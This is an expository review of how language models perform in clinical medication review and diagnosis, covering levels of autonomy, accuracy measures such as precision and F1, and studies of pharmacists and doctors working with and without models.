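# Language models in complex clinical reasoning: working under a clinician's review or acting alone

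## The modes of use and how their performance is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. Because letters, exam answers and prescriptions are all text, one model can attempt all of them. In medicine, its use has spread from paperwork to suggesting diagnoses, checking medicines and planning treatment.

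Language models can be used in two basic modes. In co-pilot mode, the model gives advice or a draft, and a clinician decides each case. In autonomous mode, the model's decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case. Co-pilot mode continues the approach of older clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a warning that two of the patient's drugs interact.

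### What makes a case complex

An invented patient, a 76-year-old woman, has advanced kidney disease, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia, and has had a heart attack. She takes twelve medicines, including low-dose aspirin, perindopril for blood pressure, tramadol for back pain and metoclopramide for nausea.

She is not unusual. Mulej, Marinović and colleagues (2026), in *The First 24 Hours of Hospital Admission*, recorded the medicines of 100 people aged 65 or over admitted to a kidney ward in Zagreb. The median patient had 12 other illnesses and took nine medicines, and 48% took ten or more. Some 62% were taking at least one drug that the official product information rules out at their level of kidney function. The researchers also counted 10.9 potentially significant drug interactions per patient. About 90% of these called only for closer monitoring, so a reviewer who reports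 every one will make the few that need action hard to find.

Guidelines are of limited help because most deal with one disease at a time. The trial protocol *Effectiveness of a multidisciplinary team-delivered deprescribing intervention* gives this as a reason why kidney patients take so many drugs. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Tramadol can build up in the body when the kidneys fail, but stopping it leaves the woman in pain, and the common anti-inflammatory painkillers can damage her kidneys further. Her record may not show why she started tramadol, whether she still takes it, or what she most wants from treatment.

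There is not always one right answer. Mulej and colleagues cite an earlier study of older kidney patients in which three standard tools for spotting unsuitable prescriptions flagged at least one in 91%, 70% and 42% of patients.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 and since surpassed by newer ones, on the records of 277 adults in north-west England. One was a frail woman of 80 with heart failure and kidney disease, who had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. Guidelines supported each suggestion, but the reviewing clinician judged the plan inappropriate for her. The model generally scored lower for patients on more medicines, averaging 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for those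 on up to four and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy for gaps in a model's knowledge. Software searches a chosen source, such as the official monograph for metoclopramide, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. But Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that a search can return outdated or conflicting sources, and that models often cite papers that do not fully support their claims.

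Better facts would also prevent only some failures. Normand and colleagues ran their model without retrieval and sorted its 178 failures by cause. Only 25 (14%) were factual, such as mistaking Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for an opioid. A lookup would catch that error, but it would help much less in the case of the frail woman of 80, where every drug had a textbook reason but the plan as a whole was wrong.

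### Five levels of autonomy

The quality of a model's answer is separate from what the model is allowed to do with it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) sets out five levels of permission. The right-hand column shows the invented kidney patient at each level.

| Level | What the software does | The kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies background information | Explains how kidney failure affects the way the body clears tramadol |
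| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends something for this patient | Flags her metoclopramide dose as too high for her kidneys and suggests a lower one |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a clinician must authorise | Writes the new prescription and holds it until her doctor signs |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within preset limits, with no approval of the individual case | Lowers the dose itself, under a rule the hospital has agreed |
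| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and changes the plan as results arrive | Adjusts her blood pressure drugs month after month from her readings and blood tests |

Co-pilot mode covers A1 and A2, and autonomous mode covers A3 and A4. At A0 the model decides nothing about a patient.

A doctor who accepts the advice at A1 must still open the prescribing screen and enter the order, whereas at A2 the order is ready and the doctor releases it with one click. At A2 a doctor still considers this woman's case and approves the change, but the single click may make approval too easy, so Liu requires the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

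At A3, nobody reviews the model's decision for an individual patient before it takes effect. A committee has chosen the drug, the limits and the conditions under which the software must stop, all in advance and for a whole class of patients. Its members did not know that this woman had hardly eaten for a week. If the rule fits her badly, or the model misreads her record, the error will reach her unless somebody catches it after the model has acted. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction, between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order, and says that human oversight is most useful before an action that is serious or hard to reverse.

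A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. The same system could order the woman's repeat blood test at A3 and advise on her painkillers at A1. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar division between cases, with the software acting alone on a defined subset and supporting clinicians on the rest.

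Proposals for where to draw the boundary are fairly cautious. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, would let routine monitoring reminders run under institutional rules. A clinician would have to accept a warning about a kidney-related dose before anything happened, with a pharmacist's help where relevant, and a physician would still make the final choice of treatment. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, likewise limits automatic execution to low-risk tasks such as watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests. Liu treats greater autonomy as optional, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently. The levels describe what software does, not who has the legal authority to prescribe.

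Level numbers mean different things on different scales, so readers who meet one elsewhere need to check which scale it comes from. Ye and colleagues use L0 to L3. Their L3 is a supervised agent that drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, which corresponds to Liu's A2. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, delegated execution begins at Level 3, which corresponds to Liu's A3.

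### Scored alone, acting alone, or monitored

The phrase "the model alone" has caused a good deal of confusion. In most studies, it means that researchers give the model a set of cases and grade its unedited answers, which don't affect anyone's treatment. The pharmacist studies report these results next to those for pharmacist and model together. The NHS evaluation also worked this way, with a clinician grading the recommendations the model made from past records.

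Oversight differs from grading answers afterwards, though reports sometimes confuse the two. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI agents connected with nursing. In 13 of them, the system met all the reviewers' criteria for an agent, and only two of those 13 tested nurses and software working together live. In other reports, nurses rated outputs or helped with design, which gave them no control over the system while it ran.

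A model acts alone on patients only when its output changes their care without a clinician's approval. A high score for a model tested alone is some evidence of how it would perform in that role, but the test leaves out most of what surrounds a clinical decision, such as whether the pharmacy questions an odd prescription or who notices when the patient gets worse.

Monitoring software as it acts is different from approving its actions beforehand. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the idea of a human in the loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". A diagram from the association separates three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the software acts independently while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the software decides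 and acts without review.

A model with a human on the loop is in autonomous mode, because its decisions take effect before the human reviews them. For example, a nurse monitoring doses on a screen might reverse the kidney patient's dose change on Tuesday, after the patient has taken Monday's tablets. A model that interviews the patient without a doctor present but holds its plan until a doctor has reviewed it is in co-pilot mode. The timing of the review determines the mode but does not guarantee that the review is good. El Arab and colleagues point out that a professional at the end of a workflow may lack the information, time or means to stop what is happening.

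### Counting right and wrong answers

Most tests use vignettes, written patient cases that are usually tidier than a real record. Normand and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only 5% of studies used real patient data. Researchers compare the model's responses with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, which usually comes from an expert panel. In medication review, the model is often tested on finding drug-related problems, which are events or circumstances of drug therapy that interfere, or could interfere, with the desired health outcome.

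The NHS evaluation supplies a set of real counts, with one clinician's judgment as the reference standard.

| | Clinician found a problem | Clinician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 206 true positives | 12 false positives |
| Model passed the patient | 0 false negatives | 59 true negatives |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real problems that the model finds: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 206 ÷ 206 = 100%.
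- Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the model correctly passes: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 59 ÷ 71 = 83.1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 206 ÷ 218 = 94.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.97.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision that found only a tenth of the problems would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. However, F1 does not account for true negatives. A program that flagged all 277 patients would have a specificity of zero but an F1 of 0.85, because so many of them had a problem.

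Precision also depends on who is in the sample. Normand and colleagues deliberately included many patients at high risk, and 74% of the final group had a problem. If a model with the same sensitivity and specificity screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had a problem, it would find all 100 and wrongly flag about 152 of the others. Its precision would fall to about 40%.

The table counts each patient once, as a true positive if the model flagged any real problem. For the woman on twelve medicines, noticing the metoclopramide and missing the tramadol would count as full success. Normand and colleagues therefore also checked whether each output was fully correct. Among the 206 patients with problems, the model identified all the issues correctly in 121, and in 71 of those it also proposed the right intervention. Adding the 59 patients it correctly classified as having no problems gives 130 fully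 correct outputs out of 277, or 46.9%, although the model's sensitivity on the same patients was 100%.

The reference standard can also be wrong. The NHS clinician saw the model's answer before judging it, which encourages agreement. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times per patient. Patients it had passed the first time passed again in only 62.9% of repeats. The researchers calculated that a model this inconsistent should have agreed with the clinician on about 87.8% of patients. It actually agreed on 95.7%, and they treat the difference as a minimum estimate of how much anchoring on the model's answer raised agreement.

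*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.2 on 100 notes about multiple sclerosis, in which the model had a recall of 0.921 and a precision of 0.734. A later check suggested that some of the findings counted as false positives were real and that the human annotators had missed them.

### From scores to patient outcomes

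A vignette score can show that a model, given the relevant facts in an organized form, reaches an answer that experts accept. Researchers can give the same case to a model and fifty doctors, and can include dangers that are rare in practice, without harming anyone. But whoever wrote the vignette has already done part of the clinical work by deciding which facts matter. The kidney patient's actual record might contain an outdated medicine list, and Barone and colleagues warn that a technically accurate answer based on such a list may still be inappropriate. Scores can also depend on the form of the question. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who rewrote licensing-exam questions so that "None of the above" became the correct choice. Accuracy dropped, in one instance from 85% to 60%.

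Even a perfect score on real records would be a process measure, which records what clinicians or software did, such as whether someone spotted the excessive dose and whether a doctor lowered it. A patient outcome is what then happened to the woman, such as a fall, a bleed, a hospital admission or a month with less nausea. Some studies use judgment to estimate outcomes from process results. In the NHS evaluation, an experienced clinician estimated what each of the model's failures would have led to if someone had followed the advice unchecked. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%, and judged one case potentially severe because the model advised stopping a drug that controlled the patient's heart rate. These are one person's forecasts, and no patient followed the advice.

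Access to a model can reduce clinicians' errors without measurably improving patients' outcomes. Normand and colleagues summarise a trial in Nairobi clinics in which clinicians with access to GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patient-reported short-term outcomes differed only modestly between the two groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both findings can hold because many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and severe harm is rare enough that a trial may include too few cases to show a benefit even when errors fall substantially.

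## Medication review by pharmacist, model and both together

In many hospitals, a pharmacist checks patients' drug orders and contacts the doctor if something looks wrong. Software already helps with this, mostly by applying fixed rules. For example, an alert appears if an order for tramadol matches a stored rule about kidney disease. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, cite a pooled analysis of 68 trials in which such systems improved prescribing behaviour by 4.4%.

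However, a rule triggers an alert whenever its conditions match, whether or not the warning matters for that patient. Most of the interactions in the Zagreb kidney patients, for example, required only closer monitoring. Doctors who see many such warnings stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. Ong and colleagues cite reports of doctors overriding as many as 95% of safety alerts.

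A language model can read the clinical note as well as the drug list, so it might raise fewer irrelevant warnings. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment by Savage and colleagues in which a model checked whether a standard reminder about preventing blood clots applied to each patient. These checks cut unnecessary alerts by 20%.

Rule-based checks may still be worth keeping alongside a model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in the recorded actions of clinical AI agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote among language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The test did not include doctors' prescriptions, though. Ong and colleagues did not compare their model with a rule-based system, partly because such systems vary so much between hospitals.

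### How a review works

The review starts with the clinical note and the list of drug orders, which are already text in a hospital with electronic records. If the prescription is on paper, the model must first read an image of it, which introduces errors. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian outpatient prescriptions, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each invented about three entries per prescription and Claude Opus 5 nearly four, some of them in the medication details. A pharmacist who sees only the model's transcript cannot tell that these entries were invented.

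Software then looks up information about each drug. Ong and colleagues split every drug monograph into four parts, covering side effects and contraindications, how the drug works, interactions, and dosing. A search program fetched the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question.

Next, the model works through a series of checks, which the same group published in a 2024 preprint, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*. The model must confirm that there is a reason for each drug and check its dose against the patient's age, kidney function and liver function. It must look for allergies, contraindications, likely side effects, and interactions that call for a change or a test. It must also look for untreated conditions and for two drugs that do the same job, and consider the patient's preferences. For the invented 76-year-old woman with kidney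 disease, the dose check should flag the metoclopramide.

Finally, the model combines its answers into a note with recommendations. The pharmacist accepts, edits or rejects each recommendation, adds anything the model missed, and contacts the doctor about the problems that remain. The doctor still has to change the order, so two people must approve the model's advice before it affects the patient's treatment.

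Ong and colleagues also propose a version for hospitals with too few pharmacists. The model would screen every order, and pharmacists would review only the ones it flagged. No pharmacist would check the rest, so the model would in effect be operating in autonomous mode for those orders.

### Singapore: six pharmacists and 91 errors

To test the co-pilot, Ong and colleagues wrote 40 vignettes containing 91 prescribing errors adapted from their hospital's error reports. The patients were complicated, with a median of 13 drug orders per case, and 16 of the 40 had moderate to severe kidney disease. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, 48 moderate harm, and 14 little or none.

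Six pharmacists from two hospitals took part, four with two to five years' experience and two with more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight cases with the model's advice and a different seven or eight without it, at least a day apart. The order of the two sets was random. They had 90 minutes for each set, or about 12 minutes a case. An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and contained nothing that put the patient at significant risk.

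The researchers chose their model by testing five on the vignettes. Gemini Flash found the fewest errors (16%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most (51%). Because they later tested the co-pilot on the same cases, the results probably overstate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance a little. Newer models have long since surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both together |
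|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 46% | 51% (in validation) | 61% |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.35 (in validation) | 0.57 |
| Serious errors found | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

(The paper's abstract says the co-pilot was 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone on serious errors, which implies the figure of about 44%.)

Only about a third of the problems the model raised were on the panel's list, so forwarding all of its advice would have sent doctors many false alarms. When pharmacists decided what to keep and what to add, precision rose to 0.57, slightly higher than when they worked without the model. This suggests that they filtered out many of the false alarms. The gap between 66% and 52% on serious errors amounts to about four of the 29.

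However, these differences could easily be due to chance. Ong and colleagues compared the accuracy of the three modes and got a p-value of 0.38, so if the modes were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up 38% of the time. Results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 17.7 points for the co-pilot and 21.1 for pharmacists alone. If those are spreads across the six pharmacists, the 15-point gap between the two has a standard error of about 11 points (the square root of (17.7² + 21.1²) ÷ 6). The true benefit could be large or zero.

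The paper also gives two F1 scores for the co-pilot, 0.59 in the abstract and 0.49 in the results. The higher score follows from its precision and recall: 2 × 0.57 × 0.61 ÷ (0.57 + 0.61) = 0.59. The lower one might be an average of F1 scores from separate cases, which can differ from the formula's result, but the authors don't explain it. For pharmacists alone, the results section reports 0.45, while the formula gives 0.49. The co-pilot's gain is therefore 0.10 using the formula or 0.04 using the scores in the results. Comparing the abstract's 0.59 with the 0.45 in the results would overstate it.

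#### Worse on doses

Dosing was the only category in which pharmacists did worse with the model, finding 43% of errors with its advice and 52% without it. This matters because inappropriate dosing was among the three most common problems in the vignettes, and complicated patients with failing kidneys often need their doses adjusted.

Ong and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on general text rather than up-to-date dosing guidelines, which differ between regions and hospitals. They also cite a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. Perhaps a note that didn't mention a dose reassured some pharmacists who would otherwise have questioned it, but their study could not test this.

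Co-pilot performance on dosing also declined in the 2024 preprint, which used GPT-4 with retrieval. Its authors suspected that GPT-4 had trouble reading the tables in drug monographs. That can't explain the later result, because the Claude co-pilot worked without retrieved monographs.

More recent evidence also suggests that free chatbots, at least, are weak at dosing. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, in *User Beware*, asked several of them for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The answers were confidently worded but varied widely, often disagreed with the published evidence, and sometimes cited sources that did not exist.

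#### Retrieval and the earlier version

Retrieval helped four of the five models in the Singapore study but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of errors without it and 49% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages may have contained irrelevant material or conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and that the search may have been too crude for questions that need clinical reasoning.

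In their 2024 preprint, GPT-4 found 29.5% of errors without retrieval and 35.5% with a simple version that fetched five passages. A more elaborate version that fetched 20 passages found 42.6%, but its precision fell from 0.41 to 0.32 because it raised more false alarms. The researchers chose the simple version for their co-pilot.

In that earlier study, three junior pharmacists working with GPT-4 found 54.1% of 61 errors, while GPT-4 alone found 31.1%. No pharmacist worked without the model, so the pharmacists might have found just as many errors unaided. The 2025 study added a pharmacist-only arm for comparison.

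### Shanghai: 213 outpatient prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, sampled 213 prescriptions that a Shanghai teaching hospital had issued in October and November 2025. The review was retrospective, so it changed nobody's treatment.

Two junior pharmacists, each with one to two years' experience, reviewed the prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist had the model's help and the other did not, with a two-week break between rounds. Two supervising pharmacists, who had not seen any of the answers, set the reference standard and found faults in 62 prescriptions.

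Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the hospital's own server so that no patient data left the building. Their lookup was simpler than the Singapore team's. The software used each drug's code to find its official package insert and added the relevant parts to the model's input. If a drug had no entry, the system flagged it for the pharmacist to check by hand.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both together |
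|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prescriptions caught, out of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| False alarms, out of 151 sound prescriptions | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct overall, out of 213 | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |

The pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 faulty prescriptions when they worked alone, but only one when they worked with the model. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

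Pharmacists and the model together also did better than the model alone, because the pharmacists removed some of its false alarms. The model flagged 77 prescriptions, and the pharmacists accepted 66 of these alerts and overrode 11. Ten of the overrides correctly removed a false alarm, and one dismissed a real fault. Five of the accepted alerts were false alarms that the pharmacists missed.

Pharmacist review corrected ten of the model's wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, raising the number of correct prescriptions from 198 to 207. An exact test on those 11 changed answers gives a p-value of about 0.01, but with only two pharmacists it is hard to know how far the result would apply to others.

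The model missed no faults, so the pharmacists improved on its work only by removing false alarms. The study therefore can't show how well they would have caught faults that the model overlooked. Their results without the model give some reason to doubt that they would have caught them reliably.

The supervising pharmacists later rechecked prescriptions that they had passed but someone else had flagged, and decided that three were faulty after all. These three were among the five "false alarms" that the pharmacists had accepted, and counting them as real errors raises the pair's accuracy to 98.6%. The supervisors were no longer blind to the results when they rechecked, which may have made them more willing to agree.

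#### Faster review

Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes per prescription to 1.12. The model took another 15 to 30 seconds per prescription, but it had processed the whole batch beforehand, so the pharmacists did not have to wait.

Liu and colleagues think pharmacists saved time partly because they didn't have to look things up and partly because they concentrated on the flagged prescriptions. They warn that busy pharmacists may stop checking the rest properly. In this sample that would have done no harm, because every prescription the model passed was sound. It would matter with a model that misses problems, and they recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

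#### Fewer false statements

Without the package inserts, the model made a false claim about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, such as a wrong dose or an interaction that doesn't exist. With the inserts, the number fell to 10, eight of which involved interactions.

This is compatible with the Singapore finding that retrieval failed to help the best model. Qwen3-14B is small and probably had more gaps in its knowledge for retrieval to fill. Looking up a drug by its code also avoids fetching a passage about the wrong drug, which can happen when software searches by meaning. And the two teams measured different things; a model can make fewer false statements without finding more errors.

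#### Why the two studies are hard to compare

The Shanghai cases were much simpler than the Singapore ones, so the gap between Shanghai's 97.2% and Singapore's 61% does not show that the newer system was far better. The median Shanghai prescription had two drugs, compared with 13 orders in the Singapore vignettes. Of the 67 faults in the 62 Shanghai prescriptions, 51 were drugs that did not fit the diagnosis, 11 were wrong doses and five were duplicated treatments. The sample contained no significant interactions or confirmed contraindications, so how well the system would find them is unknown.

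The Shanghai model also received only the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and current prescription, with no kidney results, allergies or previous medicines. For the woman on twelve medicines, it would have compared her metoclopramide dose with the insert's range without any information about her poor kidney function.

Scoring also differed. The main Shanghai figures measure whether the reviewer correctly classified each prescription as faulty or sound, whereas a correct answer in Singapore had to identify each error and propose a suitable remedy.

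The Singapore co-pilot scored higher on error detection than the model or clinician alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues wrongly describe it as "significantly higher". Their own study is stronger evidence that a model can help pharmacists, though it tested a narrower and easier task, with junior staff who had more room to improve.

Alert fatigue could also return in ordinary use. In the Shanghai sample, 29% of prescriptions were faulty, and about 80% of the model's alerts were right. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were faulty, about 35% of its alerts would be right. That is still far better than a system whose alerts doctors override 95% of the time, but pharmacists would spend most of their effort dismissing false alarms.

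### Newer models on written cases

In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions covered ten specialties and contained 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of them, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 52% and ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) 45%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its last place is little evidence of how OpenAI's current models would perform.

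These scores count only the problems found. The researchers recorded false alarms but left them out of the main result, so a chatbot that flagged almost everything could have scored well.

The chatbots did best at spotting the wrong dosage form or route, finding 78% of such errors on average, but they found only 41% of the drugs that did not fit the diagnosis. This is surprising because most of the faults in Shanghai were of this second kind, and a small model there flagged every faulty prescription. Qwen3.5-Plus, from a newer generation of the same family, found just 17% of the drugs that did not fit the diagnosis in the competition cases. Those cases may have been harder. The Shanghai software also put each drug's approved uses into the model's input, which made the task closer to comparing two texts than to a test of memory and reasoning.

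The gap between models and pharmacists also depends on the form of the question. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave 100 textbook questions to 27 pharmacists and a range of models. On questions with one correct option, Grok 4 scored 94% and the most senior pharmacists 90%. On questions with several correct options, the best model got 80% completely right and the pharmacists 20% to 23%.

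Both the models and the pharmacists scored much lower when they had to name the problem and write out a remedy than when they chose from a list of options, which had made them look more capable than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, averaged 0.43 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.32. The leading models outscored the pharmacists in every format. However, the pharmacists sat the exam without the reference books they would normally use at work, whereas those in Singapore could consult the hospital's guidelines throughout.

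### When the model chooses the drugs

Writing a whole regimen is harder than reviewing somebody else's prescription, and much harder than renewing one that a doctor has already chosen.

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), Chase, Most and colleagues asked four models to write regimens for seven invented intensive care patients. Seven specialist pharmacists judged each regimen. They found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen, depending on the model, and would have continued only 55% to 67% of the drugs.

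Most of these errors were choices the pharmacists thought they could improve on, such as a drug taken twice a day when a once-daily one would do. Across all seven cases, the typical pharmacist counted 19 such choices and one outright mistake by GPT-4. But pharmacists also reported at least one life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their ratings of GPT-4 and 57.1% of their ratings of Claude 2.

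Those figures are shares of the 49 ratings each model received, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of regimens. The pharmacists often disagreed. At least one of them saw a life-threatening recommendation in three of GPT-4's seven regimens and in all seven of Claude 2's. The paper appeared in November 2025, but the researchers ran the tests in autumn 2023, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

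*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models using the records of 584 real hospital patients. Each of its 1,547 questions gives the model a patient's record, including laboratory results and earlier treatment, up to a moment when the doctor placed new orders. The model must then pick the right drugs, doses and routes from a list that mixes the doctor's actual orders with five wrong ones.

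The researchers designed the wrong options so that general knowledge alone could not rule them out. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, one wrong option might be amoxicillin-clavulanate, a penicillin that would be reasonable for someone without the allergy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, choosing exactly the right set of orders in 46% of questions. This is a strict measure, since one missing or extra drug makes the whole answer wrong. The highest F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 0.77. Some errors came from overlooking facts plainly in the record. In others, the model failed to draw the right conclusion from what it had read. Performance fell later in a hospital stay, when there was more history to take into account.

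A weakness of the answer key is that whatever the doctor ordered counts as correct. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and found nearly all clearly inappropriate, but this does not show that the doctors' choices were the best.

### Reviews of real patients' records

Normand and colleagues had a clinician judge each case in their NHS evaluation after finding that they could not use past decisions as the answer key. The records barely indicated which patients had needed a change in their medicines. Within three months, doctors changed the medicines of 30.8% of patients whose earlier medication reviews had recorded a problem and 30.2% of patients whose reviews had recorded none.

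A reviewing pharmacist would have to catch the kinds of errors that clinician found. Besides the 25 factual errors, there were 153 failures of judgment. In 51, the model was too confident when it should have sought more information. In 49, it applied a guideline without adapting it to the patient, as it did with the frail woman of 80. In 30, it was wrong about how care works in the NHS, and in 23 it had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it.

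Some of these mistakes would be easy to spot. One woman took ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, even though it had been told in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a particular dose.

Other errors would take more thought to catch. A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation was taking amitriptyline, which can make both worse. The model correctly recommended stopping it, but at once, when she needed a gradual reduction. Another patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the model advised withholding the methotrexate. The interaction was real, but stopping the drug could have brought back a serious illness, and the right step was to ask the specialist. Advice like this may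 be harder to reject than an invented fact, because a pharmacist who looks up the interaction will find that it is real.

Nobody in the study worked with the model as a co-pilot, so it is unknown how often a pharmacist would have caught these failures. The study's set-up probably made some of them more likely. The records contained only coded entries, without written notes, so the model lacked much of the reasoning behind a prescription. The researchers had told it to be decisive because they did not want it to refer every patient to a doctor. It also had no way to ask for missing information.

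Normand and colleagues also ran other open models on the same patients and scored them automatically from 0 to 1. Their main model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.46, and a smaller version of it averaged 0.33. MedGemma, which Google had trained further on medical material, scored 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary Gemma model. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its score to 0.44 because it raised more false alarms. The secure computer system that held the records was not powerful enough to run the largest models available at the time.

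## Diagnosis and treatment decisions in trials with doctors

A doctor making a diagnosis has to think of possible explanations for the symptoms and test results, and a language model might help by suggesting one the doctor has overlooked. Several research teams have tested this in randomised trials, mostly with written cases.

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign doctors to two groups. Both groups can use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and one group also gets a language model. The doctors read the cases and write answers in their own words. Graders then score the answers against a rubric without knowing which group each came from. Most teams also report a score for the model alone.

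### GPT-4 and diagnosis

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use GPT-4. The cases were based on real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers during training.

For each case, the doctors listed their three leading diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. If the 76-year-old woman with kidney disease became drowsy and confused, for example, a doctor might list a build-up of tramadol, an infection and a stroke. Her failing kidneys would support a tramadol build-up, while a high temperature would count against it. The next steps might include stopping the drug and testing her urine.

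Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, plus up to two points each for the findings supporting it and the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned up to two points. The percentages in the paper are consistent with a total of 19 points per case, with the last two for the next steps.

The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated a benefit of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. This interval makes a large benefit unlikely, but as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, a modest benefit is still possible, and the result does not show that the two groups performed equally well. Both groups took about nine minutes per case.

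GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. This widely discussed result is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of doctors, because only the doctors were randomly assigned. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups were similar in skill, so a difference between them can be attributed to GPT-4.

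The 92% also comes from only 18 answers, because the researchers ran GPT-4 three times on each of the six cases. Three runs of one model are much less informative than answers from three different doctors, since the runs share the same knowledge and gaps. The confidence interval for the 16-point lead ran from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas each doctor had to work out how to use GPT-4 during the timed session. GPT-4 might have scored quite differently with a prompt written by someone else.

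### GPT-4 and treatment

Treatment decisions often have several defensible answers. A 2 cm lump in the upper part of a lung may well be cancer, but the best next step depends on the patient. It might be an immediate biopsy for someone in hospital who is unlikely to return for follow-up, or a series of scans for someone who does not have long to live.

The example comes from a second trial by much the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024 with 92 doctors and five cases. The researchers revealed each case in stages, so the doctors had to adjust their plans as new information arrived.

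This time GPT-4 improved doctors' scores. Doctors who used it averaged 43.0% and those who didn't averaged 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it, but that figure comes from only 25 answers.

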